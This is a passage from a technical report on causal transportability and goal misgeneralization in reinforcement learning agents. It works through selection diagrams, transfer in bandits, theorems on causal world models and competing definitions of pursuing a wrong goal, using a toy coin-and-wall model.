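The formula was easy to derive because the graph is small and has no hidden common causes. For larger graphs, researchers use the do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions. One rule lets us add or drop an observation, another lets us exchange an intervention for an observation, and the third lets us add or drop an intervention. Each rule applies only when a particular independence holds in the graph. Our derivation used the rule for observations to drop the selection node, and dropped do(π) from the layout's probability on the same grounds as the rule for interventions.

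Bareinboim and Pearl proved in 2012 that the rules of do-calculus are complete for transporting causal effects. If a transport formula exists, some sequence of these rules will produce it. If no sequence does, at least two models fit the diagram and all the available data but give different answers for the new environment. No method could then find the answer without further data or stronger assumptions.

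Park and Lee use a later version of the test that covers several old environments, using any mix of observational and experimental data. It splits the target quantity into factors, one for each group of variables connected by hidden common causes. A factor is transportable from an old environment if no selection node for that environment points into the group and the data from that environment determine the factor. The whole quantity is transportable if and only if every factor is transportable from at least one environment.

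Park and Lee give an example in which neither of two sources is enough alone. The causes run from A to B to C to the outcome Y, and hidden factors also connect some of the variables. One source has a different mechanism for A and supplies only observations. The other has a different mechanism for C and supplies an experiment that set both A and C. The effect of setting A in the new environment is

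P\*(y | do(a)) = Σ_{b,c} P¹(c | a, b) P²(b, y | do(a, c))

The first source supplies the response of C, which is the same there as in the new environment. The second source supplies everything else. Its mechanism for C is unusual, but this doesn't affect the result because the experimenters replaced that mechanism.

In the coin-and-wall model, each variable forms its own group. The factors for the wall, the agent's action, its end point and the reward can all come from training data. The factor for the coin, P\*(c | w), must come from deployment because the selection node points to the coin. The test therefore shows that training data alone cannot determine the return, and that the designer needs to measure only how often the coin is on the wall's side at deployment.

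The guarantee assumes that the diagram is right. It also concerns exact probabilities, so a formula can exist even when we have far too little data to use it. And because it makes no assumptions about the form of the mechanisms, a quantity that fails the test might still be computable if we knew, for example, that every mechanism was linear.

When no formula exists, we may still find the range of possible answers. Jalaldoust and colleagues search over all the models that fit the diagram and the data, and report the worst result a given predictor could have under any of them. In simple cases with discrete variables, they can turn this search into a linear programme. For larger problems, they represent the mechanisms with neural networks and make two environments share a network wherever the diagram has no selection node. The remaining uncertainty comes from real differences between the environments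 that the diagram permits, so more data from the old environments does not remove it.

### Predictors that survive the change

Researchers applied selection diagrams to prediction before the recent work on agents. Subbaswamy and colleagues consider a designer who has no data from the new environment and wants a predictor that will work there. They call a predictor stable if it is independent of every selection node.

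Their example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking causes lung cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, but the records don't include who smokes. Hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers, so the selection node points to aspirin use. A system trained on the records will treat aspirin use as a sign of smoking, and therefore of cancer, but that sign may be misleading at another hospital.

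One remedy is to leave out the unstable features, but here that would remove every feature. Aspirin use depends directly on the hospital's policy, and chest pain is informative about aspirin use, so a diagnosis based on either or both is unstable. Without them, the system could only report how common lung cancer is.

Subbaswamy and colleagues instead predict as if someone had assigned aspirin use from outside. Let T be lung cancer, K chest pain and M aspirin use. Their predictor is

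P(T | K, do(M)) ∝ P(T) P(K | T, M)

The system no longer depends on the hospital's prescription policy, but it can still take into account that a patient's pain might be worse without the aspirin. The general algorithm searches the possible interventional predictors and chooses the one that performs best on held-out data. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that it returns only stable predictors, and that if it fails, no stable interventional predictor exists. It also succeeds on strictly more problems than leaving out features does.

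In simulations of the aspirin problem, ordinary regression was more accurate than the stable predictor when the prescription policy was close to those in training. As the policy moved further away, the error of ordinary regression grew quickly, while the stable predictor's error did not. On real records of hourly bicycle rentals, with each season in turn as the new environment, the stable predictor had the lowest error of four methods in three of eight tests and the highest in two. Subbaswamy and colleagues had to guess the causal diagram for this dataset, so the mixed result may reflect a wrong diagram, or shifts too small for stability to help.

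In the coin-and-wall model with the blurred view, the task is to predict the coin's side. The selection node points to the coin, so the algorithm discards the wall and keeps the blurred view, which gives 90% accuracy in both environments. Unlike invariant risk minimization, this method works even if the rule for the coin never varied in training, because the designer specifies that the rule may change.

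Jalaldoust and colleagues give another example in which an effect of the label predicts it better than its causes do. They compare three classifiers in an invented problem with two training environments and one new one. The first used the label's causes and an unstable feature, and had errors of 1% and 4% in training and 49% in the new environment. The second used only the causes and had an error of 20% everywhere. The third used a single effect of the label, which a rule of relying only on causes would forbid, and had errors of 3% and 5% in training and 4% in the new environment.

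Jalaldoust and Bareinboim show that compressing the input can destroy transportability, much as it can stop a shift from being a covariate shift. They call a representation transportable if, for each value of the representation, the expected label is the same in every new environment that fits the diagram and the old data. In their example, a label depends on a list of binary features whose frequencies may change. The full list is transportable, but the number of ones in it generally isn't, because lists with the same number of ones can have different expected labels, and the mix of those lists may change.

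### Learning to act from data gathered elsewhere

Several recent papers use transportability to help an agent learn in a new environment. Two of them concern bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, sees the resulting reward and tries to maximize its total reward. The agent's regret is how much less total reward it earns than it would by always choosing the best action.

Park and Lee study a problem in which each action sets one or more variables in a causal graph, and the agent has data from other environments. Their algorithm first uses the selection diagram to compute each action's expected reward in the new environment, or a range for it if no transport formula exists. It then discards every action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit. From the remaining actions, it chooses the one with the most optimistic estimate, keeping each estimate within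 the range already computed for that action.

In one simulated task, the old data gave these ranges for the four available actions:

| Action | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0, B = 0 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| A = 0, B = 1 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| A = 1, B = 0 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| A = 1, B = 1 | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The third action earns at least 0.83, so the algorithm could drop both actions with B = 1 before trying any of them. After 50,000 rounds, its regret averaged 48, compared with 130 for a similar algorithm that knew the causal graph but had no old data. In two other tasks, its regret was 39% and 55% of the other algorithm's.

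These figures come from the 2025 version of the work. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) revises that version and two related papers, correcting statements, algorithms and proofs and adding or recomputing some experiments. Its regret guarantee assumes that the ranges are valid. If the designer left out a selection node, the ranges could be wrong and the agent might discard the best action. It would not discover the error, because the algorithm never tries an action it has discarded.

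*Transfer Learning in Latent Contextual Bandits with Covariate Shift Through Causal Transportability* (Deng, Kyrki and Baumann, 2025) studies a different difficulty, in which the agent can't see the condition that determines the best action. In its example, a car has to choose between driving policies for different kinds of weather, using only camera images. The old dataset records the weather as well as the images. In the new environment, the weather has a different distribution but affects images and rewards in the same way, so the selection node points to the weather.

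If the agent simply reuses the old relationship between images and rewards, it can do worse than an agent that starts with no data at all, which researchers call negative transfer. An ambiguous image might usually have meant rain in the old environment and snow in the new one. With k for the hidden condition and o for what the agent observes, the correct formula is

P\*(r | o, do(a)) = Σ_k P(r | k, a) P\*(k | o)

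The old data supply the first factor. The second is harder, since nobody records the hidden condition in the new environment. When k and o each have two values, the agent can work out how common each condition is from the frequency of the observations:

P\*(k = 1) = [P\*(o = 1) − P(o = 1 | k = 0)] / [P(o = 1 | k = 1) − P(o = 1 | k = 0)]

Bayes' theorem then gives P\*(k | o). Lipton and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate a label shift from a classifier's outputs. For images and other complex observations, Deng and colleagues approximate the second factor with a neural network that learns to infer the hidden condition.

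In simulations with binary variables, agents that reused the old relationship did much worse than agents that learned from scratch. The new method avoided this problem, but it was not significantly better than one of the agents that learned from scratch. It had a clearer advantage on more complex data, where it needed less training in the new environment than either alternative. Those tests used artificial problems built from infant development records and images of handwritten digits, with five repetitions each. With the digits, the network did not reliably recover the new distribution of the hidden condition, so its better performance is not evidence that it estimated every part of the formula correctly.

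The coin-and-wall model shows what happens if the node is in the wrong place. Suppose an agent sees only the wall, and a designer applies the method of Deng and colleagues with the coin's side as the hidden condition. The method assumes that the wall is just as informative about the coin as before. At deployment, the wall is on the right half the time, and the formula correctly concludes that the coin is too:

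(0.50 − 0.02) / (0.98 − 0.02) = 0.50

The agent sees no sign of a change, so it still assigns probability 0.98 to the coin being on the wall's side. It heads for the wall and succeeds half the time. The two-valued version of the algorithm updates its estimates from what it observes, not from the rewards it earns, so it would keep making this mistake.

Liao and colleagues consider agents that have to learn entirely from old records, without trial and error. Another common problem with these records is that hidden factors may have affected both the actions and their results. For example, a driver may brake because the road is icy, and ice also causes accidents, so braking can appear to cause accidents. If the records also come from several places with different mechanisms, pooling them can make the errors worse.

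The method combines transportability with standard tools for handling hidden common causes, such as instrumental variables, which influence the action and affect the result only through that action. Together, these let different datasets each supply part of what the agent needs to know about the new environment. The method estimates these parts, calculates how uncertain each estimate is, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case return within that uncertainty. This keeps the agent away from actions that look good only because the records contain few examples of them.

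Liao and colleagues prove upper bounds on the gap between the chosen policy's return and the best possible return. In the simplest setting, with one decision at a time and linear models, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. They extend the method to sequences of decisions under stronger assumptions, including Gaussian noise in the transitions, and report numerical experiments that support it.

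Choosing a policy by its worst-case return doesn't help if the records include no layouts where the coin and the wall are apart. Every action could fail in those layouts, so the coin-seeker and the wall-seeker both have a worst-case deployment return of 0.50, and the method ranks them equally.

All these methods treat the reward as a variable in the graph and estimate how much of it a policy or an action will produce. For a frozen agent, a transport formula can predict that the return will fall from 0.98 to 0.50, which is a good reason not to deploy the agent. A learning agent can use transportability to identify better actions sooner. But the formula gives 0.50 for both the memoriser and the wall-seeker, so we can't infer from the predicted return which goal a policy pursues, or whether it pursues one at all.

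## Does the place of the change in the diagram show whether the goal or the capability failed?

A transport formula gives the wall-seeker and the memoriser the same return, but the selection diagram behind it also shows which mechanism changed. One might classify failures by that mechanism, so that a change in where the rewards are would cause a goal failure, and a change in the dynamics (the rules by which actions lead to new situations) would cause a capability failure. If this classification were right, a designer could tell from the diagram which kind of failure to expect, without studying the agent.

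### Why the location looks informative

Langosco and colleagues suggest that in reinforcement learning, capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward function. Ngo and colleagues draw a similar distinction with their example of a planner that predicts consequences and rewards separately. If the dynamics change, the predictions of consequences become outdated and the agent makes mistakes. If only the coin moves, those predictions still hold, so the agent runs and jumps as well as before, and any mistake should come from the predictions of reward.

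CoinRun fits this account well, since only the coin moved and the agent kept its skill.

Langosco and colleagues describe a correspondence between parts of the agent's understanding and parts of its environment, but changing one part of the environment doesn't necessarily expose a fault in the matching part of the agent. For example, moving the coin changes where the agent earns the reward but not the reward function, since a coin gives the same reward in the middle of a level as at the end. An agent can respond badly to this change in several ways.

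### One change, two failures

The wall-seeker and the memoriser are a counterexample. They have the same selection diagram, with a single selection node pointing to the coin, and they fail in the same levels, the wall-seeker by going to the wall and the memoriser by standing still. A rule based only on the diagram must give both failures the same label, so it mislabels one of them.

To tell whether the goal or the capability failed, we need to know how the policy responds to layouts that separate the coin from the wall, and the diagram has no selection node for that response. The two agents already differed in this response when training ended, and changing the coin's position only made the difference matter more often.

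Langosco and colleagues illustrated both failures in a small grid world, starting from a policy that had mastered a maze with fixed start and goal positions. When the goal position moved, a policy with the wrong goal reliably went to the old location. When the start position moved, a policy that had memorised its route got stuck. Both changes alter the initial state, so a selection diagram would mark each with a node pointing to that variable.

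Distinguishing a moved goal from a moved start doesn't fix the rule either. If only the goal moves, a policy that just repeats a memorised sequence of moves arrives at the old location, as does a policy that is trying to get there. We would need to move the start as well to tell them apart.

Changes in the dynamics can also expose either a goal failure or a capability failure. The sphere agent's misleading new partner changed the transitions, and the agent followed it competently, so the failure was in the goal. For a capability failure, suppose someone reverses the controls in the coin-and-wall model, so that choosing "left" moves the agent right. The coin-seeker then ends on the side away from the coin in every level, and its return falls from 1.00 to 0 (calculations on this model are the report's own).

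| What changes | Competent pursuit of the wrong goal | Loss of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Where the reward lies | the wall-seeker goes to the wall | the memoriser stands still |
| Dynamics | the sphere agent follows a partner that is wrong | the coin-seeker uses reversed controls |

When the controls are reversed, the agent's orderly behaviour is better explained by outdated knowledge of the controls than by a goal of avoiding coins. An observer who saw only the new levels might conclude that the agent was skilfully avoiding coins, but doing so would have earned nothing in training, so it isn't a proxy goal in the sense used here. If the agent returned to the coin after learning the new controls, with no change to what it was pursuing, that would confirm that its knowledge of the controls had been outdated.

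The diagram can still rule out some explanations. If the only selection node points to the coin, walking works as it did in training, so new physics did not cause a policy's failure. The policy may still fail to use its ability to walk, as the memoriser does. The diagram therefore limits which skills the change could have made obsolete, but it can't show whether the policy uses the skills that still work.

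### The repainted coin

Some failures are hard to classify even when we know how the agent responds. Langosco and colleagues introduce the CoinRun result by saying that an agent "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, and may competently navigate to the wrong place instead. They classify the result as a wrong goal, but failing to recognize the coin sounds like a fault of perception.

Suppose every training coin is gold and the deployment coins are blue. The designer wants coins of any colour, and the reward rule reflects this. An agent meets a blue coin on the left and a wall on the right, and heads for the wall.

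It might be the wall-seeker, which ignores coins of every colour. But it might also be a searcher, an agent that pursues the coin, recognizes it by its gold colour, and goes to the wall when it sees no gold. The searcher's choice is sensible given its training, in which the coin was beside the wall 98% of the time. Their returns depend on which mechanisms change:

| Change at deployment | Searcher | Wall-seeker |
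|---|---|---|
| Coin on a random side, still gold | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Coin placed as in training, now blue | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Coin on a random side and blue | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If both mechanisms change at once, the agents can't be told apart, because both go to the wall in every level. The change in the first row does distinguish them, so a designer who suspects a failure of perception should keep the coin's familiar appearance and move it away from the wall. The searcher can be repaired by teaching it what a blue coin looks like, which may require only labelled pictures, but the wall-seeker needs rewards in levels where the wall and the coin are apart.

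A third agent, the gold-seeker, is harder to identify. It wants gold things and goes to coins only because they are gold. Like the searcher, it goes to gold coins wherever they are and tries the wall when it sees no gold. If we put a gold ball opposite the blue coin, both agents go to the ball, the searcher because it mistakes the ball for a coin and the gold-seeker because it wants the ball. They choose the same action for every picture, even though the searcher has a perceptual fault and the gold-seeker has the wrong goal.

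We could decide between the two descriptions by finding out whether the agent treats colour as evidence of something else. If we could tell the agent that coins are now blue and the ball is worthless, the searcher should go to the blue coin, while the gold-seeker should still go to the ball. This test only works if the agent can take in and use that information. A frozen policy that turns one picture into one action can't, so both descriptions imply the same behaviour for it. They might still correspond to different internal structures, but no test of the policy's behaviour in this task would show that.

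Looking inside the network may not show whether the goal or the capability failed. Indirect evidence suggests that the real CoinRun agent's late representation leaves out the coin. Poor perception may have prevented the agent from pursuing coins. Or the agent may have learned early to run to the end of the level, and training would then have put little pressure on the network to keep information about the coin.

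We can't tell from the selection diagram either whether the goal or the capability failed. We could give the agent the same image by painting the coin blue, which changes how the level begins, or by putting a coloured filter over its camera, which changes how its observations are produced. The selection node points to a different mechanism in each case, but the agent does the same thing.

### Two parts of the agent

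The fault within the agent is a better basis for the distinction than the location of the change. We can divide the agent into a world model, which represents how the environment works and what the agent's actions do, and a utility, which ranks the possible outcomes. A capability failure comes from a faulty world model or from failing to use it, whereas a goal failure comes from using an adequate world model to pursue the wrong utility. The coin-seeker with reversed controls has a capability failure and the wall-seeker has a goal failure, whatever mechanism in the environment has changed.

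Some agents are built roughly this way, including PlaNet, which Ngo and colleagues describe. PlaNet learns one model that represents the current state, one that predicts the next state after an action, and one that predicts the reward in a given state. To act, it generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the totals to refine its plan. If the reward model has learned a robust representation of desirable outcomes, Ngo and colleagues would count those outcomes as the agent's goals.

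If the agent's components are separate, a developer could test the learned reward model directly by replacing it with the true reward function and leaving everything else unchanged. If the agent then did well in the new environment, the learned reward model was at fault. If it still failed, the fault lay elsewhere. The test is limited because the reward model takes the agent's internal state as input, not the world itself. If that state omits the coin, even a perfect reward rule can't take the coin into account, which is another form of the repainted coin problem.

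Planning agents can also head for the wrong place because of false beliefs. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies agents that generate their own target states while planning. Most of them trusted hallucinated targets that they could never reach. An agent chasing such a target could look to an observer as if it had adopted a strange goal. Zhao improved the performance of various kinds of planning agent without changing their reward, by adding a component that rejects targets it estimates to be infeasible. This suggests that the fault was in the agents' beliefs about what they could reach.

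### What robustness requires

Theoretical work also supports this division. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions under many distribution shifts. They represent each decision problem as a causal influence diagram and measure an agent by its regret, which is how far its expected utility falls below the best possible.

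The shifts they consider are local interventions, which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. Examples are placing a coin on the left and moving every object two steps to the right. An experimenter can also mix such interventions at random. The shift in the coin-and-wall model is such a mixture, because it places the coin on the left with probability 0.50 and on the right otherwise. The agent is told of the intervention before it chooses its policy.

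Richens and Everitt prove three main results:

1. If we know the optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, we can almost always reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities for all the direct and indirect causes of the utility.
2. If the agent's regret is small instead of zero, we can reconstruct an approximate model. For small regret, the errors in its probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak causal connections may be missing.
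3. In the other direction, a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to find an optimal policy for any utility that depends on the modelled variables.

The first result fails only in finely tuned cases. For instance, a variable might affect the spread of the utility but not its average, so changing that variable would never change the best decision.

We can see how the reconstruction works in a version of the coin-and-wall model where the agent sees neither object but learns which interventions are in force. It earns 1 for choosing the coin's side, and the obstacles are always passable, so we can ignore the end point. Suppose that with probability q the experimenter sets the wall on the right and lets the coin follow its usual rule, and otherwise puts the coin directly on the left. Let p be the probability that the coin is on the right after someone sets the wall there. The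 expected reward for going right is pq, and for going left it is

(1 − p)q + (1 − q) = 1 − pq

The two are equal when q = 1/(2p). In our model p is 0.98, so an optimal agent switches from left to right when q reaches about 0.51. An experimenter who doesn't know the rule for the coin can find this switching point by watching the agent's choices, then calculate p from it. Repeating the procedure with the wall on the left would show that the coin follows the wall, so the graph contains the arrow W → C.

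Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables and a choice between two actions. In their more realistic example, a doctor moves to a ward whose patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know approximately how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

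A coin-seeker that can see the coin doesn't need to know how levels place coins, because going to the coin is optimal wherever the experimenter puts it. Richens and Everitt exclude problems in which the best policy never depends on the environment. But they count hiding some of an agent's inputs as a shift, and a coin-seeker that had to find a hidden coin would need to know how the coin's position relates to the wall.

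The original proof also assumes that the decision doesn't influence the utility by changing the environment. This assumption holds for classification, but not for a robot that moves objects or an agent that walks through a level. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version without this assumption and shows how to apply it to sequences of decisions in which the agent observes only part of the state.

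*Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), an earlier workshop paper, illustrates the extension with an agent that controls a sprinkler. The agent gains utility if the grass is wet and loses utility for using the sprinkler. Its decision affects utility through the grass, so the original theorem wouldn't apply. The paper's algorithm requires the experimenter to know the decision's immediate effects and their probabilities in advance. It therefore takes as given part of what we would ordinarily call the agent's capability, and reconstructs the rest of the environment from the agent's choices.

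### The goal remains open

These theorems make the idea of a world model more precise, but they don't identify the agent's goal. Richens and Everitt assume that we know the utility function, and they don't consider shifts that change it. The workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan also requires a fully specified utility function. But in goal misgeneralization, we don't know which utility function the agent pursues.

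The assumption matters even in the small example. An agent that switches at q = 0.51 and values both sides equally must have p = 0.98. If the agent instead valued a coin on the right twice as much as one on the left, it would be indifferent when 2pq = 1 − pq, and the same switching point would imply p = 0.65. The switching point is therefore consistent with either an accurate belief and equal values or a less accurate belief and unequal values. An experimenter could distinguish the two agents by always placing the coin directly, since the first would then switch at q = 0.50 and the second at about 0.33, but this would still require assuming that both agents care about coins.

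The third result shows most clearly that competence doesn't determine the goal. The same accurate model of the environment can be used to derive an optimal policy for any utility defined on its variables. The doctor's knowledge of the ward would be just as useful to someone who wanted to harm the patients. A planner that knew how walls and coins are placed could use that knowledge to reach either one, so making its model more accurate would not make it pursue the coin instead of the wall.

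The goal does affect how much an agent needs to know. The theorems recover only the causes of the utility, and in the coin-and-wall model the coin isn't a cause of reaching the wall. A wall-seeker could therefore have zero regret for its own goal under every shift in the coin's position without knowing anything about coins. An accurate model of how coins are placed would show that an agent knew more than wall-seeking requires, but not that it wanted coins, because agents can learn things they don't need.

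The theorems are also hard to apply to an agent that has already failed. If a shift always puts the coin opposite the wall, the wall-seeker's regret for the intended goal is 1.00, the largest possible, so the theorems imply nothing about its world model if we use the intended utility. They apply only after we replace that utility with the right proxy. We therefore need a good guess about the agent's goal before we can use its robustness as evidence of knowledge.

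Real agents also aren't robust to every local intervention. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than the full model. An agent could therefore have accurate knowledge of one part of its environment and be seriously wrong about another, and its failures may combine goal and capability faults.

### Whether a model-free policy has two parts

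The division is clearest in planners with separate components. Many agents, including the CoinRun agent, are model-free, meaning they learn without an explicit model that predicts the consequences of actions. Does such an agent contain a world model and a utility, or do these terms only describe what it does?

An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that the theorem of Richens and Everitt is about behaviour and doesn't establish internal structure. An outside algorithm can question a robust agent and reconstruct a causal model from its answers, but the agent need not use that model to choose its actions. The post compares this with a classic result in decision theory, which lets us assign a utility function to anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy certain axioms but doesn't show that the person consults one. The post also objects that the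 theorem's agent learns about each intervention directly, whereas real agents must detect changes through senses that are themselves part of the world.

Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, which means that anyone who had the policy could answer the same causal questions. This is enough to predict the agent's behaviour under the shifts considered, but it doesn't guarantee that a developer could find a utility inside the network and replace it.

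Evidence from trained networks is mixed. Ngo and colleagues consider how far model-free policies plan towards internal goals an important open question. They cite signs of planning that carried over to problems harder than those in training, and an agent in a simple car-racing game that learned to predict the effects of its actions without being trained to. These findings show that some of the necessary elements can emerge, but not that they form two separable parts.

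The CoinRun agent gives a reason for caution. Its training algorithm learns an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation. The critic seems a natural place to look for the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates on 950 images and found that it valued images from the end of a level far above the rest, whether or not they showed a coin. When they made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, but the actor went through and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

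A developer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, but the actor's behaviour fits "move right" better. Both parts had learned something other than the coin, and what they learned differed. Finding a component that assigns values isn't enough to identify an agent's utility, because that component may have no control over what the agent does at deployment.

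Hadshar notes that in real settings the wrong goal may often produce a capability failure. For example, a system might learn that tumours photographed next to a ruler are malignant. It could be very good at detecting rulers but would be incompetent at detecting malignant tumours in more varied pictures. Hadshar adds that people are unlikely to deploy a system that fails so badly. The system has lost its capability if we judge it by the task its designers cared about. We can call it competent only by specifying another task, and that choice may not correspond to anything inside the system.

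In an interview that Hadshar cites, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna says we can describe the known examples as systems that learned the wrong goal, but can't establish that they learned a goal at all, because they may be following a wrong heuristic instead. She thinks diagnosing them properly would require better tools for examining networks from the inside.

Hadshar also considers whether this distinction is misplaced, since a sufficiently capable system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal representations. That seems right for deciding whether to deploy the system, but its internal structure matters more for repairing it. A developer can replace the reward model in an agent like PlaNet, but in a single network that maps images to actions, training that changes what the agent pursues may also change what it can do.

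## How can competent pursuit of the wrong goal be defined?

A system that detects rulers instead of tumours is competent or incompetent depending on the task we judge it by. A definition of goal misgeneralization therefore needs a rule for which tasks count, and three published definitions use different rules. All three are meant to exclude plain breakdowns, such as the failure of a CoinRun agent after Langosco and colleagues corrupted its images by changing the contrast. The wall-seeker and the memoriser are harder cases, because both fail in an orderly way and earn the same reward in every level.

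### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to calculate from a system's behaviour alone the probability that it is an agent. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system mechanically and explaining it by its beliefs and goals. They call a system a device if we describe it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if we describe it by the function it optimises.

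Some systems are better described by their mechanism and others by a goal. Newtonian physics predicts a falling stone's path, whereas a wish to reach the ground would not explain why the path is a parabola. A network that plays Go is better described by its goal, which takes a few words to state, because its mechanical description is a huge list of weights. A thermostat is borderline, since "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature".

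Langosco and colleagues turned this into a definition of goal misgeneralization. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a policy did in one run. The agent mixture and the device mixture each give it a probability:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

The first sum runs over possible reward functions R and the second over possible devices d. The weights η express how plausible each one is before we see any behaviour. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives

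P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over its test trajectories. The same calculation suggests which goal the policy is pursuing, because the probability of each reward function R given τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

To compute p_agt(τ | R), we need to assume how an agent with goal R would act. Training a new agent on every possible R and recording what it does would take far too much computation. In their test, Langosco and colleagues instead assumed an agent that usually takes the best action for its goal and makes a mistake with probability ε. They averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1 and treated devices the same way.

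The test used a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four possible moves. Each possible goal was either to reach one particular accessible square or to reach the intended goal wherever it was. A device could respond only to the type of square in front of it and the direction of its last move. In the table, a smaller negative log-probability means a better fit.

| Trajectory | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
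|---|---|---|---|
| Normal: shortest path to the usual goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization: shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure: random moves from a new starting place | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust: shortest path to the moved goal | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates the two failures clearly, but Langosco and colleagues constructed these trajectories themselves instead of recording trained agents. For the capability failure, they generated 50 random moves, but if the path crossed the memorised route, it followed that route to the goal. Fifty random choices among four moves have a negative log-probability of 50 × ln 4, or about 69, which is also the device mixture's score. Neither mixture predicted that trajectory better than chance, so the test shows little about a policy that fails in a regular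 way.

The memoriser is such a policy. Suppose we watch it and the wall-seeker in 20 deployment levels each, five of each layout. The possible goals are reaching the coin and reaching the wall, with equal weights. A device is any fixed rule that assigns one of the three actions to each of the four layouts, so there are 3^4 = 81 devices, also with equal weights. When an agent or device makes a mistake, it takes either of the two wrong actions with equal probability. All calculations on the coin-and-wall model are this report's own.

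A goal or rule that fits all 20 actions gives them a probability of

∫ (1 − ε)^20 dε = 1/21

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. One that fits ten actions and misses ten gives

∫ (1 − ε)^10 (ε/2)^10 dε ≈ 2.5 × 10^−10

The goal of reaching the wall fits all of the wall-seeker's actions, so its p_agt is about 1/2 × 1/21, or 0.024. Its p_dev is about 1/81 × 1/21, or 0.0006, so the probability that it is an agent is 0.976. The memoriser has the same p_dev, but each of the two goals fits only half its actions, so the probability that it is an agent is less than one in a million.

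The definition therefore includes the wall-seeker as a case of goal misgeneralization and excludes the memoriser, provided that a return of 0.50 counts as low. The definition sets no threshold for this. A return of 0.50 is low compared with the coin-seeker's 1.00, but higher than the 0.33 that would result from choosing among the three actions at random.

Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights for goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. They computed the mixtures only for the grid. For the video games, they considered it enough to show that a plausible proxy goal fitted the agent's behaviour.

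### A goal that fits and a capability that remains

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that would cover any learning system, including language models that learn from a prompt. It depends on two notions:

- A model is **capable** of task X in setting Y if developers can quickly tune it to perform X well there, compared with learning X from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting a prompt or training on a small amount of data.
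- A model's behaviour is **consistent with a goal** to perform X in setting Y if the model already performs X well there, without further tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs if the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal in the test setting, but its behaviour there is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Shah and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues' definition does not require these capabilities. Without that requirement, an agent that could no longer achieve the intended goal might count as having the wrong goal merely because its behaviour fitted another.

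They illustrate the idea with an assistant that books flights for a user called Alice. It scores each flight on its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, which correctly predict both of her recorded choices but later lead it to book an expensive night flight.

Shah and colleagues assume for this example that quick tuning means changing the three weights. The assistant is then capable of following Alice's preferences, and even of always choosing the most expensive flight. It isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because that would require a feature it doesn't have. They call the question of what counts as quick tuning thorny and describe their definition of capability as provisional.

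The capability requirement doesn't distinguish between our two policies. If each policy is a table with a response for every layout, changing two responses turns either one into the coin-seeker. The policies might differ more if they were networks, because a network that had discarded information about the coin would have to learn to detect it again, although it could keep its skill at running and jumping. Whether this retraining counts as quick tuning depends on how much faster than learning from scratch quick tuning has to be.

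The distinction therefore depends on whether the memoriser's behaviour is consistent with another goal. It perfectly performs the task "go to the coin when it is beside the wall, and otherwise stay in the middle". Shah and colleagues want their examples to include a non-trivial task on which the model scores almost as well as possible, but they don't define "non-trivial". Most people would probably reject the memoriser's task because it describes a failure as if it were a goal, but the definition gives no grounds for rejecting it.

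The coin-seeker with reversed controls ends up opposite the coin in every level, so its behaviour is consistent with avoiding coins, and learning the new controls would let it reach them again. As worded, the definition would therefore also classify its outdated knowledge of the controls as a wrong goal, even though it still seeks coins.

We can exclude this case by requiring the other goal to fit the agent's training behaviour too, as it does in all of Shah and colleagues' main examples. But the memoriser's task meets this requirement, since it describes what the memoriser did in every training level.

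### Causal influence diagrams

Friedl and colleagues define competent pursuit of the wrong goal in causal terms. They developed the definition while studying how to train AI systems to report honestly what they know, and they use causal influence diagrams throughout.

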